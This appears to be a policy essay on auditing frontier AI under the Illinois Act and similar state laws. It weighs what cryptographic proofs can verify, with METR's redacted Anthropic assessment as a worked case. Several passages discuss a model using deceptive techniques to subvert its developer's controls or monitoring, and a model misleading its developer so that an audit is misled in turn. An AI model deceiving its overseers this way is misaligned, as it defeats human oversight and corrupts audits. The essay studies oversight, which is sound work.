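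California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, and that New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets employees sue over retaliation, but all three states leave the fines to their attorneys general. Audits may spread further, as DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license auditing organisations.

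### Eight tasks

| Task | What the Illinois Act provides | Exact enough for a proof? | Evidence that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm which model the auditor is examining | A release date and description, but no fingerprint | Yes, once the developer publishes a commitment | A commitment to the whole system, with proofs or attestations for sampled answers |
| Confirm that the developer ran the promised tests and reported every result | Summaries of assessments and results | Yes, if the framework names the tests, the scoring rule and the number of runs | Certified scores, a log of every run started, whistleblowers |
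| Check dates and logs | Deadlines, such as 30 days to publish a changed framework | Mostly | Hashes in a public log |
| Check that compute and safeguards are as declared | A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and security practices that the developer chooses | The number, largely; the safeguards only if the framework specifies exact software or settings | Compute accounting, attestation, inspections, attempted break-ins |
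| Judge whether the tests fit the danger | A reference to capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | No | Specialists in weapons and cybersecurity, and tests of the auditor's own |
| Interpret surprising results | A duty to explain deviations from the requirements | No | Raw records, interviews, searches for hidden objectives |
| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A review by the developer of whether its safeguards are adequate | No | A written argument that others can challenge |
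| Answer for the decision | The lead auditor's signature, and fines for the developer | Only the question of who signed | Named people, regulators, courts |

The first task shows that making a claim checkable can take little effort. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system an auditor inspected is the one they are using, or that the transcript of the inspection is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where a hash now normally identifies each component. The Act already requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form, to help people verify claims about models, and adding a hash of the model would take almost no effort. However, the hash would not settle when a changed model needs a new report, because the Act requires one after a "substantial" modification, and changing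 a single weight out of 400 billion produces a completely different hash.

Proofs about registered tests cannot reveal a test that the developer ran privately and never registered, but an employee might. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts whistleblower protections as a verification mechanism alongside software and hardware. The Illinois Act requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to whoever made the report.

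Dates are among the easiest items, because a developer can put a hash of each document in a public log. The log shows only that a document existed by a certain date, though, and some deadlines start from an event that nobody can timestamp. The 72 hours for reporting an incident, for example, begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. (That duty is in a different section of the Act and strictly outside the audit, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents.)

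Under the Act, a model's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas a simple cap would not specify whether these count. So a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is over the threshold. It is unclear from the definition whether the total also includes the operations that another model used to write the training data.

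The Act also counts deception as an incident when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show materially increased catastrophic risk. This definition concerns what a model has done, so the legislators did not have to define a deceptive goal. But somebody still has to recognise the technique as deceptive and judge how much it increases the risk. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software ran all year without learning whether it missed such an incident.

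An assessment can also be inadequate when all its figures are genuine. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. A proof that Anthropic had added up the survey answers correctly would not have weakened this objection.

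### METR's assessment and the redactions

METR has also worked under confidentiality terms like those the Illinois auditors will face. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half people full-time, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

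Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose where a redaction mattered. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

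Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside four companies, and METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment was about how to speed up AI research, so the evidence an overseer most needed was also what a competitor would most want.

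Confidential access let METR find things that an outsider could not. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones, and a company can't prove an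 expectation in the way it can prove a score.

### What a proof could have shown outsiders

Zero-knowledge proofs could have covered some of METR's findings without exposing the data behind them:

| Finding | What Anthropic could have proved | What would still have needed expert reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a capability index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | A stated calculation on committed scores gives 1.9 | Which models to include, and how well the index measures ability |
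| Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration | Committed compute totals grew no faster than a stated rate | Whether the totals include everything relevant |
| Staff felt about 12 times faster at their own work | The votes in an informal poll average about 12 | Whether feeling faster means that models improve faster |
| AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration | Nothing, because METR had no formula for it | The whole judgement |

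Cryptographic proofs would have helped the first finding most. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. Anthropic could have committed to the scores and proved the result of each calculation, so that outsiders could verify how much the answer depends on the method. The scores themselves would need separate certificates, because these proofs would cover only the calculations.

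A zero-knowledge proof hides the data but not the result of a calculation, and outsiders can work out data by combining several results. If ten models have an average score of 140 and the first nine average 138, the tenth must have scored 1,400 − 1,242 = 158. So somebody would have to limit which calculations outsiders could request.

The statement being proved also has to be public, or readers will not know what the proof establishes. METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without giving away what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. If the secret is that a certain training technique works, a proof that "technique X doubled the speed of training" would reveal it. Anthropic could publish only a hash of the description, but readers would then learn only that some unknown statement was true.

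Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations. For example, when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the companies train and test their models. The METR team members had access to the same evidence but did not all agree on the main conclusion, and a proof that the evidence was genuine would not have settled their disagreement.

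Outsiders could therefore have checked the best-known number and how much it depended on the method, but not the overall conclusion. To check the conclusion, more people need to read the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

A simpler use of cryptography would help with any redacted report. The auditor could commit to each paragraph separately and sign the list of commitments. Readers of the public version could then confirm that the developer had only blacked out paragraphs and not reworded any. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep the full report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards. If a court or investigator obtained that copy, they could use the commitments to check whether it was the one the auditor signed.

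### From goals to checkable claims

Governments that want to verify each other's promises also have to turn a general aim into something an inspector can check. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. The paper examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verifying them.

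Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of such claims. One is that the model running on certain chips is a specific model that has passed certain tests. Suppose two governments agree that no company may use a dangerous model for its own research. They could turn this into a claim in three steps:

1. They decide which abilities make a model dangerous.
2. They choose tests for those abilities and a maximum score for each.
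3. They require that every model on the declared chips have a fingerprint on the list of models that passed.

Each of the three approaches could then cover part of the audit. Inspectors and auditors could provide oversight by examining how the companies chose and ran the tests. Cryptographic proofs could connect a score to a fingerprint and a fingerprint to an answer. Infrastructure such as network taps, power meters and protected chips could show that no undeclared model was running. A machine can check the claim in the third step only because people have already made the decisions in the first two.

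Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Amodo, which is building verification tools, wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one claim. An Illinois auditor could start with the identity of the model, the record of tests and the dates. Current methods could verify all three, but not the total compute of a large fleet.

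### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | How much the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
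| 2 | More about the company as a whole, with greater access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Illinois Act does not specify a level. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues say that standards for how companies work with outside assessors are only beginning to emerge. Two auditors could both comply with the Act even if one relied mostly on the developer's summaries and the other examined the original records.

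Cryptography could help auditors move up this scale, since each proof replaces a company statement that they would otherwise have to accept. But even the highest level covers only deception by the company. If a model misleads its developer, the developer may unknowingly give false information to the auditor, who may then be wrong about the model even after ruling out dishonesty by the company.

An annual audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. One such condition is that the model has stayed the same, which is easy to monitor if the audit report includes the model's fingerprint.

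### False reassurance and wasted effort

Certificates for the easy items could make an audit look stronger than it is. Suppose a report lists 20 items and marks 17 as cryptographically verified. A reader may conclude that the model is 85% of the way to being safe. But that percentage is useless as a measure of safety if one of the other three items is whether the tests would detect the model helping someone build a biological weapon.

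The Illinois Act could make this worse because developers write their own frameworks. A company that expects praise for its proofs has a reason to promise things it can prove, such as running a named test and publishing the score. It might avoid promising to delay a release whenever its biologists are worried, because that promise would be much harder to certify, even though it could prevent more harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

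Leaving the easy items to people also takes up auditors' time and allows mistakes. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed how outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build their models. METR's assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks. If a third of a project that size went into confirming versions, dates and totals, certificates could free about nine person-weeks for reading evidence and questioning staff. A program that compares fingerprints would also catch a mismatched version number that a tired auditor might overlook.

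The second worry is a good reason to use proofs wherever the wording allows. Auditors can reduce the first through how they write their reports. They could list proved facts separately from their own judgements, give no combined score, and start with the least certain judgement that matters to the decision. The Act already requires them to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

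Auditors also need to be free to criticise the framework. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of only confirming that a company followed the approach it selected. The Illinois Act's list of required contents for the audit report does not include an opinion on whether the developer chose the right tests, but it does not prevent an auditor from adding one.
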